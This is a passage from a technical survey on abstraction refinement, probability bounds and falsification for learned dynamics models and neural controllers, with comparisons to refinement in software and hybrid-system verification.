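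A tool can avoid replaying paths if it calculates both lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains*, by Gaiser and Esparza, describes two lines of work that do this for probabilistic programs and improve the bounds by refining the abstraction. Both define the cells with predicates, and the paper proposes a technique for other kinds of abstraction.

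Game-based abstraction obtains the two bounds by assigning two kinds of choice to separate players. One player chooses the actions, as in the original system. The other chooses which state in the current cell the system is in, a choice that exists only because the abstraction has merged those states. Suppose a cell contains two states with the following failure probabilities.

| State | Action u | Action w | Worst action |
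|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x₂ | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The player who chooses actions always tries to cause a failure. The result is 0.15, the upper bound, if the other player also tries to cause one, and 0.05, the lower bound, if the other player tries to prevent it. An ordinary MDP abstraction does not distinguish the two players' choices, and minimising over both would give a lower bound of only 0.02.

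If the upper bound is within the limit, the requirement holds. If the lower bound exceeds the limit, the system violates it, and no replay is necessary. With a limit of 0.1, the bounds of 0.05 and 0.15 don't settle whether the requirement holds, so the tool should separate x₁ from x₂. In a larger model, it can look for cells where the second player picks different states for the two bounds, because merging those states affects the answer.

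### Networks with Gaussian noise

Adams and colleagues also calculate bounds from both sides, for learned models of the form

x′ = fₐ(x) + v,

where fₐ is the network for action a and v is Gaussian noise. Their abstraction is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value.

With one state variable and noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of moving from x to the cell [l, u] is

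Φ((u − fₐ(x))/σ) − Φ((l − fₐ(x))/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability depends on x only through the network's prediction fₐ(x). To bound it for a whole cell, the tool encloses the predictions by bound propagation. The highest probability occurs at the point of the enclosure closest to the middle of the target cell, and the lowest at the point farthest from it.

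Suppose we add noise with σ = 0.2 to the small network from the worked example. The table shows bounds on the probability of moving from [1, 1.6875) to the cell C = [2, 3).

| Enclosure of the predictions | Range | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0.8125, 2.3125] | below 0.00001 | 0.94 |
| CROWN | [1.15625, 1.625] | 0.00001 | 0.030 |
| Exact | [1.25, 1.625] | 0.00009 | 0.030 |

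With Gaussian noise, every cell can lead to every other, so a loose enclosure no longer adds a false transition but widens the probability interval, here raising its upper bound from 3% to 94%. Splitting the cell at 1.5 shows where the remaining risk lies. From [1, 1.5), the network's predictions are at most 1.5, so the probability of moving to C is at most 0.6%.

Gaussian noise also changes which requirements make sense. If a system has at least a 0.1% chance of failing at every step, it has at least a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. Requirements for such systems therefore usually have a time limit or a goal. A common one is to reach a target without first hitting an obstacle.

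For several variables, Adams and colleagues first change coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction and has a standard deviation of 1. They use boxes in these coordinates as cells, so the transition probability is a product of one factor per variable. The tool can then find the nearest and farthest points separately for each variable, without running an optimiser. Avoiding the optimiser matters because 10,000 cells and seven actions give 700 million transitions to bound. For lower bounds on transitions to cells that overlap the enclosure, the tool uses a tighter polytope, which takes more computation.

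The tool then searches for the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of success. For each cell, it computes a lower bound by assuming that an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities within the intervals, and an upper bound by assuming that the adversary picks the best ones for the same strategy. Adams and colleagues prove that the learned model's true probability of success under that strategy lies between these bounds.

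### Splitting the most uncertain cells

In each round, the tool splits a fixed number of cells with the highest scores. The score of a cell is the product of two quantities:

- the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success from that cell;
- the total width of the probability intervals on all transitions into the cell, summed over every source cell and action.

For example, suppose one cell has success bounds of 0.4 and 0.9 and a total incoming width of 0.2, so its score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Another has bounds of 0.7 and 0.8 and an incoming width of 3, so its score is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The tool would split the latter first. Its own result is more precise, but its remaining uncertainty can affect more of the model. (The printed formula subtracts the upper bound from the lower one, which would make the scores negative. This is evidently a slip, since the definition calls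 for positive scores.)

The tool splits each chosen box along one variable, aiming to make the enclosures of the two halves as small as possible. To choose the variable, it applies the network's linear bounds to the edges of the box and picks the direction that the bounds stretch most.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on three learned systems, using a laptop processor. The numbers of states are approximate.

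| System | Hidden layers | Actions | Final states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables | 3 × 20 neurons | 4 | 1,500 | 65 s |
| Car, 3 variables | 4 × 50 neurons | 7 | 10,000 | 36 min |
| 5 variables | 5 × 100 neurons | 3 | 15,000 | 2 h |

The car has to pass a stationary obstacle and reach a target area, and each action switches to a different steering controller. The final abstraction had about a fifth as many states as a uniform grid at its finest resolution. The tool left cells coarse where the outcome was already clear and mainly split cells in critical regions, such as around the corners of the obstacle.

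Building the abstraction for the five-variable system took an hour and a half of the two-hour total. A uniform grid with 15,000 cells would have only about seven intervals per variable, yet for a large part of the state space, the bounds showed that the system either almost always or almost never succeeds. These are bounds on probabilities, so they do not contradict the much larger cell counts needed to exclude every unsafe run of a deterministic model.

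Adams and colleagues require a 0.95 probability of success and mark a cell as failing if the upper bound on that probability is lower. The bound applies only to the current strategy, so an "almost never" result does not rule out success under another strategy. In the car experiment, some cells changed from failing to succeeding after refinement because the tool used more precise bounds to find a better strategy.

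### Uncertainty or counterexamples as a guide

The method of Adams and colleagues is a refinement loop, but it is not counterexample-guided because it never extracts a set of failing paths or checks whether the network can follow them.

A counterexample concerns a particular start state and limit. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.08, a counterexample-guided loop stops. The uncertainty score does not include the limit, so it can rank a cell with bounds of 0.01 and 0.08 above others even though tightening those bounds would not change the answer. The score also does not depend on whether runs from the start set reach the cell. If only one start set matters, a tool could multiply the score by the highest probability of reaching the cell from that set.

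Uncertainty guides refinement better than counterexamples do when the aim is a strategy for the whole state space, as in Adams and colleagues' work. One round can improve many cells, whereas the loop in Peper and colleagues' mountain-car experiment lost time by repairing one counterexample at a time. Using the uncertainty score also avoids having to replay paths whose probabilities vary with the state.

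A counterexample is useful outside the refinement loop because it gives engineers specific runs to examine and try in the environment, whereas a wide probability interval only shows where the abstraction is imprecise. Adams and colleagues did not compare their method with a counterexample-guided one, so it is unclear which would need fewer cells on the same network.

### Tighter abstractions with the same cells

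An IMDP can be imprecise even when all its intervals are as tight as possible, because it bounds each transition separately. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with noise divided into five ranges, each with a probability of 0.2. From one cell, noise in range 1 leads to cell 1 or 2, noise in range 2 to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to range 5, which leads to cell 5 or 6.

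Cells 2 and 3 can each be reached from two noise ranges, so the IMDP gives each an upper bound of 0.4. If both are unsafe, the adversary can assign 0.4 to each and the remaining 0.2 to cell 1, for a failure probability of 0.8. The real system's failure probability is at most 0.6, because only noise in ranges 1, 2 and 3 can lead to cells 2 and 3. Noise in range 5 always leads to cell 5 or 6, but the IMDP's intervals do not encode this.

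Gracia and Lahijanian replace the intervals with set-valued transitions. Each noise range has a fixed probability and leads to a set of cells, and the adversary chooses only which cell in the set comes next. They prove that the resulting bounds are at least as tight as those of an IMDP with the same cells and noise ranges. The adversary's best choice is also simple to compute, because the tool just takes the worst cell in the set for each noise range and adds up the results weighted by probability.

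They also tested an intermediate model that keeps the intervals but adds bounds for groups of cells. It was tighter than an IMDP but required solving a linear program at each step, and on the larger unicycle problems it exceeded a six-hour time limit.

The table compares IMDPs with set-valued models. The gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on success, and the guaranteed success is the average lower bound over 100 start cells.

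| System | Model | Cells | Gap | Guaranteed success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | IMDP | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.957 | 19.3 min |
| Unicycle, 2 variables | set-valued | 2,026 | 0.033 | 0.971 | 1.8 min |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | IMDP | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 13.3 min |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | set-valued | 27,001 | 0.260 | 0.707 | 27.9 min |
| Heating in four rooms | IMDP | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.857 | 1.9 min |
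| Heating in four rooms | set-valued | 20,737 | 0.021 | 0.975 | 7.4 min |

On the two-variable unicycle, the set-valued model gave tighter bounds with fewer than half the cells and in less than a tenth of the time. On the other two systems, it took two to four times as long but improved the bounds by a large margin. Its guarantee of 0.707 for the three-variable unicycle was still well below the success rate of 0.909 in simulation, so the abstraction remained quite coarse.

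These systems have known equations, but the construction needs only an enclosure of the next states for each cell, action and noise range. For a network with added noise, a tool could compute this by enclosing the network's predictions and shifting the result by the noise range. The improvement over Adams and colleagues' method might be smaller than it appears in the table, because Gracia and Lahijanian calculate their IMDP intervals by counting noise ranges, which gives wider intervals than the exact formula for Gaussian noise that Adams and colleagues use.

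Dividing the noise into ranges would also give each range a fixed probability, as the path-based method of Hermanns and colleagues requires. A counterexample could then specify a noise range for each step. If replay showed that no noise values in those ranges lead to failure, the tool could subtract the path's whole probability. Confirming a violation would be harder than ruling one out, because even if one run fails, other noise values in the same ranges might be harmless. The tool could count the path's full probability only if it proved that every combination of values in those ranges leads to failure.

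## What should be done when a counterexample fails in the real environment?

If a violation that the learned model predicts does not occur in the environment, the model is wrong somewhere along the run, and the observed run shows where. An outer loop uses this information to improve the model:

1. Search the learned model for a start state and a sequence of inputs that lead to a violation.
2. Execute the same inputs in the environment from the same start state.
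3. If the environment also violates the requirement, report the violation and stop.
4. Otherwise, add the observed run to the training data, retrain the model and return to step 1.

The loop also stops when its budget of executions runs out. Most tools look for runs with low robustness, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the requirement that x always stays below 3, the robustness is the smallest value of 3 − x along the run, so a run that peaks at 4.15 has a robustness of −1.15.

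Suppose the small network from the worked example models a machine with a mechanical stop at 2.5, and no run in the training data reached the stop. The machine's next state is the smaller of f(x) and 2.5. If the machine starts at 1.9, the network predicts a violation at the fourth step.

| Step | Network's run | Machine's run | Network's prediction from the machine's previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
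| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | – |
| 1 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

The machine never reaches 3, so the counterexample is a false alarm. The last column separates each step's new error from the error carried over from earlier steps. The network's first wrong prediction is from 2.35. At step 4 the two runs are 1.65 apart, but only 0.75 of this is new error. The new data therefore show that the network's predictions need correcting at 2.35 and above but are right at 1.9 and 2.05.

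### ARIsTEO

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, an early version of this loop for simulations that are too slow for ordinary falsification. Falsification tools often try hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a satellite model from the company LuxSpace takes about 84 minutes to simulate a single day.

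ARIsTEO fits a fast model to one run of the slow simulation, which serves as the environment. It then searches the fast model for an input that violates the requirement, trying at most 100 or 1,000 inputs depending on the benchmark. It runs the input it finds in the slow simulation. If that run meets the requirement, ARIsTEO refits the fast model to all the runs so far.

CEGAR inspired this design, but its guarantee does not carry over, because a fitted model can miss violations as well as produce false alarms.

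Menghi and colleagues compared 35 configurations of seven kinds of fast model. Two linear configurations did best, ahead of nonlinear kinds that can include neural networks. It is plausible that linear models do better when the data consist of only a few runs. They then compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an established tool that searches the slow simulation directly. The table shows how often each tool found a violation, averaged over six budgets, which ranged from 5 to 15 rounds for ARIsTEO and from 7 to 19 executions for S-Taliro.

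| Benchmark | ARIsTEO | S-Taliro |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Engine fuel control | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care device | 31% | 12% |
| Smart home, one input | 6% | 6% |
| Smart home, two inputs | 7% | 8% |

The average success rate was 48% for ARIsTEO and 24% for S-Taliro. Menghi and colleagues also estimate that ARIsTEO would be 31% faster if every execution were as slow as the satellite's. They calculated the search times for this comparison because the benchmarks run quickly.

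On the satellite model itself, ARIsTEO found a violation of each of three requirements in about four hours. In the same time, S-Taliro found no violation of the two stricter requirements. However, one S-Taliro execution took about 2.3 hours, so four hours allowed fewer than two executions. ARIsTEO succeeded in its first round every time, so the satellite study never tested the refinement step.

### Koopman models and decision trees

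Later tools replaced the fitted model with one that is easier to search. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes FalCAuN, which learns a finite automaton and model-checks it. It also describes the method behind the tool FReaK, which learns a Koopman model and searches it by reachability analysis.

A Koopman model adds functions of the state, called observables, to make nonlinear dynamics linear. For example, adding the observable z = x² to the system x′ = 0.5x, y′ = 0.8y + x² gives the linear equations x′ = 0.5x, y′ = 0.8y + z and z′ = 0.25z. A solver can then use mixed-integer linear programming to find the input sequence with the lowest robustness.

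Most systems have no exact model of this kind with finitely many observables. For x′ = x², the model needs x² to predict x, x⁴ to predict x², x⁸ to predict x⁴, and so on. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) therefore uses a fixed list of polynomials and trigonometric functions and fits the linear equations to simulated runs. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, point out that such fits also have difficulty with systems that have several equilibria. Even the small network has two, at 4/3 and 1.75.

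*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents two methods in one tool, FlexiFal. The first trains a ReLU network to predict the state at a given time from the start state and the inputs. One evaluation replaces a whole simulation, so ordinary network verifiers can search for a violation. If the counterexample fails in the real environment, FlexiFal removes that one input from the search and tries again without retraining the network. This saves time, since training took up to four hours, but the network's error remains and the next counterexample can be very close to the last.

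The second method trains a decision tree to predict a run's robustness. The conditions on the path to a low-robustness leaf describe a region of suspicious inputs, and FlexiFal executes random inputs from that region. If it finds too few violations, it adds the new runs to the data and retrains the tree.

The tree found violations in 33 of 37 problems and the network in 14. But the network method cannot express 13 of the requirements, so it found violations in 14 of the 24 problems it supports. The two methods also use different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether retraining is better than removing inputs.

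Trees need more executions than Koopman models. To find a violation of a limit on engine speed, the tree needed 51 executions on average, while FReaK needed 2.2. On a problem with a line of cars, the averages were 170 and 3. However, the tree found violations in an aircraft problem and a fuel-control problem that FReaK could not solve.

### FalConN

The tool of Kötz and colleagues, FalConN, retrains a neural model of the dynamics in every round:

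1. Train a neural differential equation, a network that outputs the state's rate of change, on all recorded runs. The network in the experiments has two hidden layers with 16 and 8 neurons.
2. Use symbolic regression to find a short formula that behaves like the network. The search combines sums, products, quotients, exponentials, sines and cosines.
3. Give the formula to an optimiser, which looks for the inputs with the lowest robustness.
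4. Execute these inputs in the environment and stop if they cause a violation. Otherwise, add the run to the data.

The formula gives the optimiser exact derivatives that are quick to compute, but it adds another approximation. A false alarm can come from the neural model, the formula, the optimiser's coarse time steps or its smooth approximation of the robustness. An engineer can narrow down the source without running anything in the real environment, by running the neural model on the optimiser's inputs. If the neural model stays safe, the false alarm came from the formula or the optimiser.

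Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on a magnet that a neural controller holds above a coil. The controller is part of the environment, and the tool chooses how the target position changes over time. Two requirements are that the magnet settle near the target within two seconds, one with a tighter tolerance than the other. The third prescribes the magnet's movement during the first three seconds. The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded and the mean number of executions in those that did. The other tools' results come from a competition in which tools could choose the shape of the input in one category but had to use a prescribed shape in the other.

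| Requirement | FalConN | FReaK, free shape | FReaK, prescribed | ARIsTEO, free shape | ARIsTEO, prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle, tighter tolerance | 10; 3.0 | 10; 2.0 | 10; 37.2 | 5; 133.4 | 10; 119.2 |
| Settle, looser tolerance | 10; 2.4 | 10; 30.9 | 10; 534.0 | 0 | 1; 55.0 |
| First three seconds | 6; 4.8 | 10; 192.3 | 10; 165.3 | 0 | 7; 11.4 |

FalConN chose its inputs freely, so the free-shape columns are the fairer comparison. It stopped each search after ten executions, while the other tools had much larger budgets. Its average on the third requirement is therefore too low, because it excludes the four searches that failed. If an engineer restarted FalConN after each failure, and the restarts were independent, finding a violation would take about 4.8 + (4/6) × 10 ≈ 11.5 executions on average. This is still far fewer than FReaK's 192, though the evidence comes from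 one simulated system.

It is less clear how much the failed counterexamples contributed. According to Kötz and colleagues, when FalConN needed another round, it was usually because the optimiser had not converged and less often because the model had mispredicted. Neither they nor Menghi and colleagues compared their loop with a version that never retrains. Their results support searching a learned model before using the environment, but do not show how much refining the model helps.

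A confirmed violation can also point to a fault in the requirement. FalConN caused violations of the settling requirements by changing the target so often that the magnet had no time to settle. An engineer might decide to exempt such inputs and leave the controller unchanged.

### Making the replay a fair test

An open-loop replay executes the recorded actions regardless of the states that result, while a closed-loop replay runs the controller in the environment, where it reacts to the states it observes. The two can give opposite results. Suppose the environment is x′ = 2x + u and the controller chooses u = −1.5x, so that x′ = 0.5x. If the environment starts 0.01 away from the model's start state, the difference doubles at every step of an open-loop replay and reaches 10.24 after ten steps. In a closed-loop replay, it halves at every step and falls to about 0.00001.

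A replay that tests whether the controller is safe should therefore be closed-loop. An open-loop replay suits a model without a controller, where every permitted sequence of actions must be considered. The magnet experiment combines the two, because FalConN fixes the sequence of targets in advance while the controller reacts to the magnet's real position.

The replay also has to start in the right state. A simulator can usually load any state, but a robot may start a few millimetres away from the intended position, and its motors may be warmer than in the earlier runs. Engineers can check whether this matters by measuring the actual start state and running the model again from there. If the model still predicts a violation and the environment stays safe, the model is wrong. If the model no longer predicts a violation, the replay tested a different run, and the original counterexample has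 still not been tested.

In a noisy environment, a single safe execution is weak evidence that a counterexample is spurious. If the violation occurs in one execution out of five, one replay misses it 80% of the time, and ten replays all miss it 11% of the time. The tool should therefore not label the counterexample spurious after one attempt, though the observed runs are still useful for training.

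The replay is also dangerous because it is meant to make the system fail. All the experiments above used simulators. On a physical machine, engineers can set a stricter limit than the real one. If 3 is unsafe, for example, they might halt the machine at 2.8. They can also halt it as soon as its run clearly departs from the prediction, because they have then already seen where the model is wrong. But if they halt early, they won't know whether the machine would have failed later in another way.

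### After retraining

Training only on the newest run can make the model less accurate on earlier ones. FalConN therefore trains a network from scratch on all the data in every round, and ARIsTEO also keeps its old data. But one new run among a thousand of equal length contributes only 0.1% of the terms in an average error, so the retrained model may still predict that run wrongly. A tool can check this without using the environment again by comparing the new model's predictions with every recorded run, especially those that exposed earlier false alarms. If an old error has returned on a run, the tool can give that run more weight in training.

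The recorded runs stay valid because the environment has not changed. The tool can keep the old cells as a starting point, but it has to recheck the abstract transitions and any proofs. It therefore makes sense to run the outer loop while executions still expose errors, and to start a compute-intensive safety proof only once the model has stabilized.

If the loop ends without finding a violation, that proves nothing about the environment. In the magnet experiment, four of the ten searches on the third requirement found no violation, although the other six found one. On the smart-home benchmarks, ARIsTEO missed existing violations more than 90% of the time.

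### Hazards that produce no counterexample

If the model omits a hazard, the search may find no counterexample to execute. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies how easily such a model can pass its tests. In one example, the model predicts a cart's movement along a track exactly, except that it omits a wall, so the simulated cart drives straight through it.

The test compares the model with the environment on N runs with random actions. Let r be the probability that a whole run touches the wall at least once. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

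(1 − r)ᴺ.

With the wall at its farthest position, r is 0.0024. The chance that every run misses the wall is about 91% for 40 runs and 9% for 1,000. It takes 1,247 runs to bring that chance below 5% and 1,917 to bring it below 1%. Requiring more accurate predictions does not help, because the model makes no error in a run that never touches the wall.

Aguilar Martín then gave the model to a planner. At every step, the planner simulates many action sequences on the model, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again. The cart earns a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind the wall. With a correct model, the planner sends the cart left and scores 17.77 on average. With the model that omits the wall, the planner sends the cart right and keeps choosing the same plan after the cart gets stuck at the wall, which happens in every episode. It then scores 0.94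 on average, or 0.02 if the wall is somewhat closer.

Random tests miss the wall because they rarely visit the places that matter for planning. For the cart, Aguilar Martín calculated the region where the tests would be guaranteed to reveal an error as large as the missing wall, assuming smooth dynamics. Only 1.9% of the planner's queries to the model fell in that region. But the planner hit the wall in all 20 episodes, so a single closed-loop run would very probably have exposed the error that 1,000 random runs can miss. Engineers should therefore test more than the model's counterexamples. They should also use the intended controller to execute some of the runs that the model predicts to be safe.

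The damage also depends on the planner. A second type of planner, which searched a narrower range of plans, lost almost nothing because its search rarely included plans that drove through the wall. It had not learned about the wall, though, and its narrow search could also make it miss real rewards.

Tests are less likely to miss a hazard when the dynamics are smooth. Suppose neither the model nor the environment can multiply the distance between two inputs by more than L in one step. If the model is wrong by η at one state and action, Aguilar Martín proves that its error exceeds a smaller tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of (η − ε)/(2L). With η = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 2, any test within 0.1 of that state and action reveals the error. The argument does not apply to a collision, because the cart's velocity jumps to zero at the wall and no finite L holds across that jump.

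### When the data contain the hazard

Observing a hazard does not guarantee that the next model will include it. In other experiments by Aguilar Martín, language models wrote the dynamics model as a program. When the data included contacts with a wall or a pendulum's stop, GPT-5.x models wrote the correct rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In 156 attempts, no model recovered the correct rule for a two-dimensional region that stops anything entering it. They often replaced the region with a limit on a single variable. A neural network may fail differently, but the tool should test any repaired model on new runs near the hazard.

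An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and stop the planner from using it where its predictions have failed. Aguilar Martín put a fence around each position where the model's prediction had not matched the environment, and the planner cut off any simulated run that crossed a fence. One contact was enough for the cart and the pendulum. With the two-dimensional region, the method failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the most distant setting. Aguilar Martín attributes these failures to the method's tie-breaking rule, which uses an unsigned distance.

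The search for violations can also be run in the environment itself. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) do this for simulated cars whose controllers rely on camera-based perception. They design a controller on a simple model, then search the full simulator for a run where it fails. Because this search does not rely on the simple model, it can find hazards that the model omits, but it requires more executions.

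When the search finds a failure, Ghosh and colleagues widen the simple model's set of possible perception outputs to include those observed in the failed run. They then design a new controller that tolerates all outputs in this set. The loop succeeds when a fixed number of searches find no failure, which does not prove that none exists.

### Verifiers that take part in learning

Two works from 2026 bring a verifier into the learning process. One, by Delgrange, is a proposal without experiments. As a robot gathers data, a verifier would track the margin by which the current model satisfies the safety requirement. If this margin became too small, the verifier could reject a change to the controller, request more data or send the robot to explore a critical area. The robot could also keep several models that fit its data and accept a new controller only if it is an improvement under all of them.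 In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a candidate model as a program, and a model checker would return counterexamples, which the language model would use to correct the program.

These ideas could help with omitted hazards if the verifier can detect where data are missing. But models that fit the same data can all omit the same wall, so agreement between them is not enough to rule out a hazard.

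*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach on games with discrete moves and no randomness. A language model plays an unfamiliar game, writes down its rules as a program and revises any rule that an observation contradicts. It then translates the rules into the language of the proof checker Lean and proves which goals cannot be reached.

In the main experiment, two game levels had action budgets one unit too small to win. All six runs produced a valid proof that the level was impossible under the learned rules, along with the smallest budget needed to win. Two of these minimum budgets were too high for the real game, 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36, because the learned rules left out moves that the smallest-budget solutions use. One model, for example, lacked the rule that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it.

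The proofs contained no mistakes, and no counterexample revealed the missing moves. The system found them only after the researchers, who knew the true minimum, told it that a win with a lower cost existed. It then played further, corrected the rules and built new proofs, after which all six costs were right. In a real application, there may be nobody to give this hint.

Pan and colleagues also compared the proofs with the game program, checking every move that the budget allowed. They could extend five of the six impossibility proofs to the real game. An exhaustive check like this is possible for a small game but not for a robot with real-valued states.

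A proof can still show where to test. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues put one wrong rule into a correct model and asked a language model to find a move whose result the faulty model predicted wrongly. It succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts without help and in 29 when given a list of the rules the proof used. Telling it which rule was wrong raised the number only to 30.

A neural dynamics model has no named rules, but its safety proof depends on particular cells. The one-split proof for the small network uses only the predictions for states in [0, 1.6875), so engineers checking whether the proof applies to the environment should concentrate their executions there. A single observed step from this range to a state at or above 1.6875 would show that the proof's invariant fails in the environment, even if the run never became unsafe.

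## How does it compare with refinement for software, hybrid systems and single networks?

Researchers have also applied counterexample-guided refinement to programs, hybrid systems and single feedforward networks, which partly resemble learned dynamics models. Programs also repeat steps, but they have readable source code. Hybrid systems, which combine discrete modes with differential equations, also have real-valued states. Single feedforward networks contain the same kinds of neurons, but researchers analyze only one evaluation of the network.

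### Predicates and proofs in software

A program's state consists of its current line and the values of its variables. Predicate abstraction keeps the line and replaces the values with the truth values of a few chosen predicates. For each statement, a solver determines which combinations of truth values can result from each earlier combination. The single predicate "the lock is held" may be enough to check that a driver never acquires the same lock twice, however many variables the driver has.

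When replay shows that a path is infeasible, many software verifiers take new predicates from the proof of infeasibility. In Rümmer's account, the tool writes the path as a logical formula and cuts it at some point into an earlier part A and a later part B. No run follows the path, so A and B contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only symbols that occur in both. The shared symbols stand for the values of the program's variables at the cut, so the interpolant is a condition on the program's state there. In the Fibonacci program, for example, one interpolant after the first pass through the loop is b ≥ 1. It leaves out the exact values and the loop counter because the proof does not depend on them.

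A tool can also compute an interpolant for each point on the path, so that each interpolant, together with the next step, implies the next one. Adding all of them as predicates removes every abstract error path of that length, though longer ones may remain.

With k predicates, each line can have up to 2ᵏ abstract states, so current tools often avoid building the whole abstract model. Lazy abstraction explores the model from the initial state, labels each node it visits with a formula, and refines only when it reaches an error. It can also use different predicates at different lines. A five-line program has up to 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 abstract states if ten predicates apply at every line, but at most 5 × 2² = 20 if each line needs only two of them.

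Bajczi and colleagues describe another way Theta avoids work. It does not need to explore a node labelled "a = 2 and b = 3" further if another node at the same line is labelled "a = 2", because the second node includes all the states of the first.

### How refinement diverges on a short loop

For example, a program starts with x at −1, repeatedly subtracts 1 from x, and fails if x is ever 0. If integers have no smallest value, x never wraps around, so it is always negative and the program is safe.

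The first abstract counterexample reaches the error without any subtraction. To refute it, the tool needs a condition that holds for x = −1 and excludes x = 0. Suppose it chooses the weakest one, x ≠ 0. The values 1 and −1 are then in the same cell, and subtracting 1 from 1 gives 0, so the checker returns a path with one subtraction. The weakest condition that refutes this path is x ≠ 1. The next path has two subtractions and produces x ≠ 2, the one after that produces x ≠ 3, and this continues forever. Each round excludes one more value from which the program would fail, but infinitely many remain.

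The strongest conditions also diverge. They describe exactly the values x takes, so they are x = −1, x = −2, x = −3 and so on. The useful condition, x < 0, is between the two extremes. It is an interpolant for the first path, and no subtraction can make it false, so it completes the proof in one round.

The endless sequence of cuts on the small network arose in the same way, because each cut used the weakest condition. The strongest conditions succeed on that network. The first is x < 1.5, and the second is x ≤ 1.5, which the network preserves.

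There are several ways to get better interpolants:

- Use a proof made only of inequalities. Combining x ≤ −1 with x ≥ 0 refutes the first path, and the interpolant is x ≤ −1, which the subtraction preserves.
- Restrict the predicates to a finite list, such as comparisons with small constants, and extend the list only when it contains no suitable predicate. The sequence x ≠ 0, x ≠ 1, x ≠ 2 then has to end, and the tool must try something else.
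- Refine with several counterexamples at once, as Theta can, so that a condition that fits only one path is less attractive.

None of these methods works on every program, since the general problem is undecidable. Theta can detect when its refinement is no longer making progress and stop. It also runs refinement as part of a portfolio, before or after other methods such as bounded model checking, which searches for violations up to a fixed number of steps.

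Rümmer also describes an algorithm that uses interpolants to enlarge the set of start states until it stops growing. The algorithm is guaranteed to find an invariant for a safe system if the set eventually stops growing and there is a number d such that every state that can reach an error can do so within d steps. The short program fails the second condition because x = n needs n subtractions, and the small network fails it because of the states just above 1.75. Systems with infinitely many states typically violate these conditions, though Rümmer adds that the algorithm tends to perform well on them.

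### From device drivers to competitions

Microsoft's SLAM project made refinement practical for software in the early 2000s. It checked whether Windows device drivers called the operating system's functions in a permitted order, and it later became the basis of Static Driver Verifier, a tool Microsoft gave to driver developers. Drivers suit the method because the rules mostly concern the order of calls and depend on few of the driver's data values.

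Linux drivers are among the benchmarks of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition ran 62 tools and had 33,353 tasks with C programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* by Beyer and Strejček (2026) gives 36,402 for the 2026 edition. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. Tools earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, and lost 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm.

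The table shows the 2026 scores of four tools. The "software systems" category contains code from real projects, including the drivers.

| Tool | Main technique | Reachability | Software systems | All proofs | All violations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | many, including refinement | 12,866 | 1,496 | 20,589 | 7,389 | 27,979 |
| ESBMC-kind | k-induction | 11,037 | 14 | 18,732 | 5,232 | 23,964 |
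| Goblint | abstract interpretation | 4,664 | 457 | 22,673 | – | 22,673 |
| Mopsa | abstract interpretation | 4,501 | 2,746 | 20,637 | 1,442 | 22,079 |
| Highest possible | | 23,331 | 7,140 | 48,413 | 12,195 | 60,609 |

CPAchecker also came first in the reachability category, ahead of ESBMC-kind and Symbiotic, according to SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026). But it combines most of the 24 techniques that the organisers list, so its score does not measure refinement alone. Goblint and Mopsa scored slightly higher for proofs, and Mopsa did much better on software systems. Both tools rely on abstract interpretation, which computes an over-approximation of the reachable states without needing a counterexample. Refinement is therefore established in software verification but doesn't dominate it, and even the best overall score was less than half the maximum.

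### Cheap checks and path fragments in hybrid systems

Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (2003), extended the 2000 refinement loop to hybrid systems. Their running example is a car on a straight road beside a canal. Its modes include driving ahead, turning back from the left or right border, and being in the canal. The continuous variables are the car's position, its heading and a timer.

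The initial abstraction has one cell for each mode, except that the initial mode has separate cells for the start states and all others. The model checker then looks for a path to the canal. The most expensive part is usually replay, because the tool has to enclose all solutions of a differential equation. Clarke and colleagues therefore use two methods:

1. A coarse check looks for the solution that comes closest to the next cell. If the smallest distance is greater than zero, no state makes the transition, so the tool deletes it. Otherwise the check treats the whole next cell as reachable.
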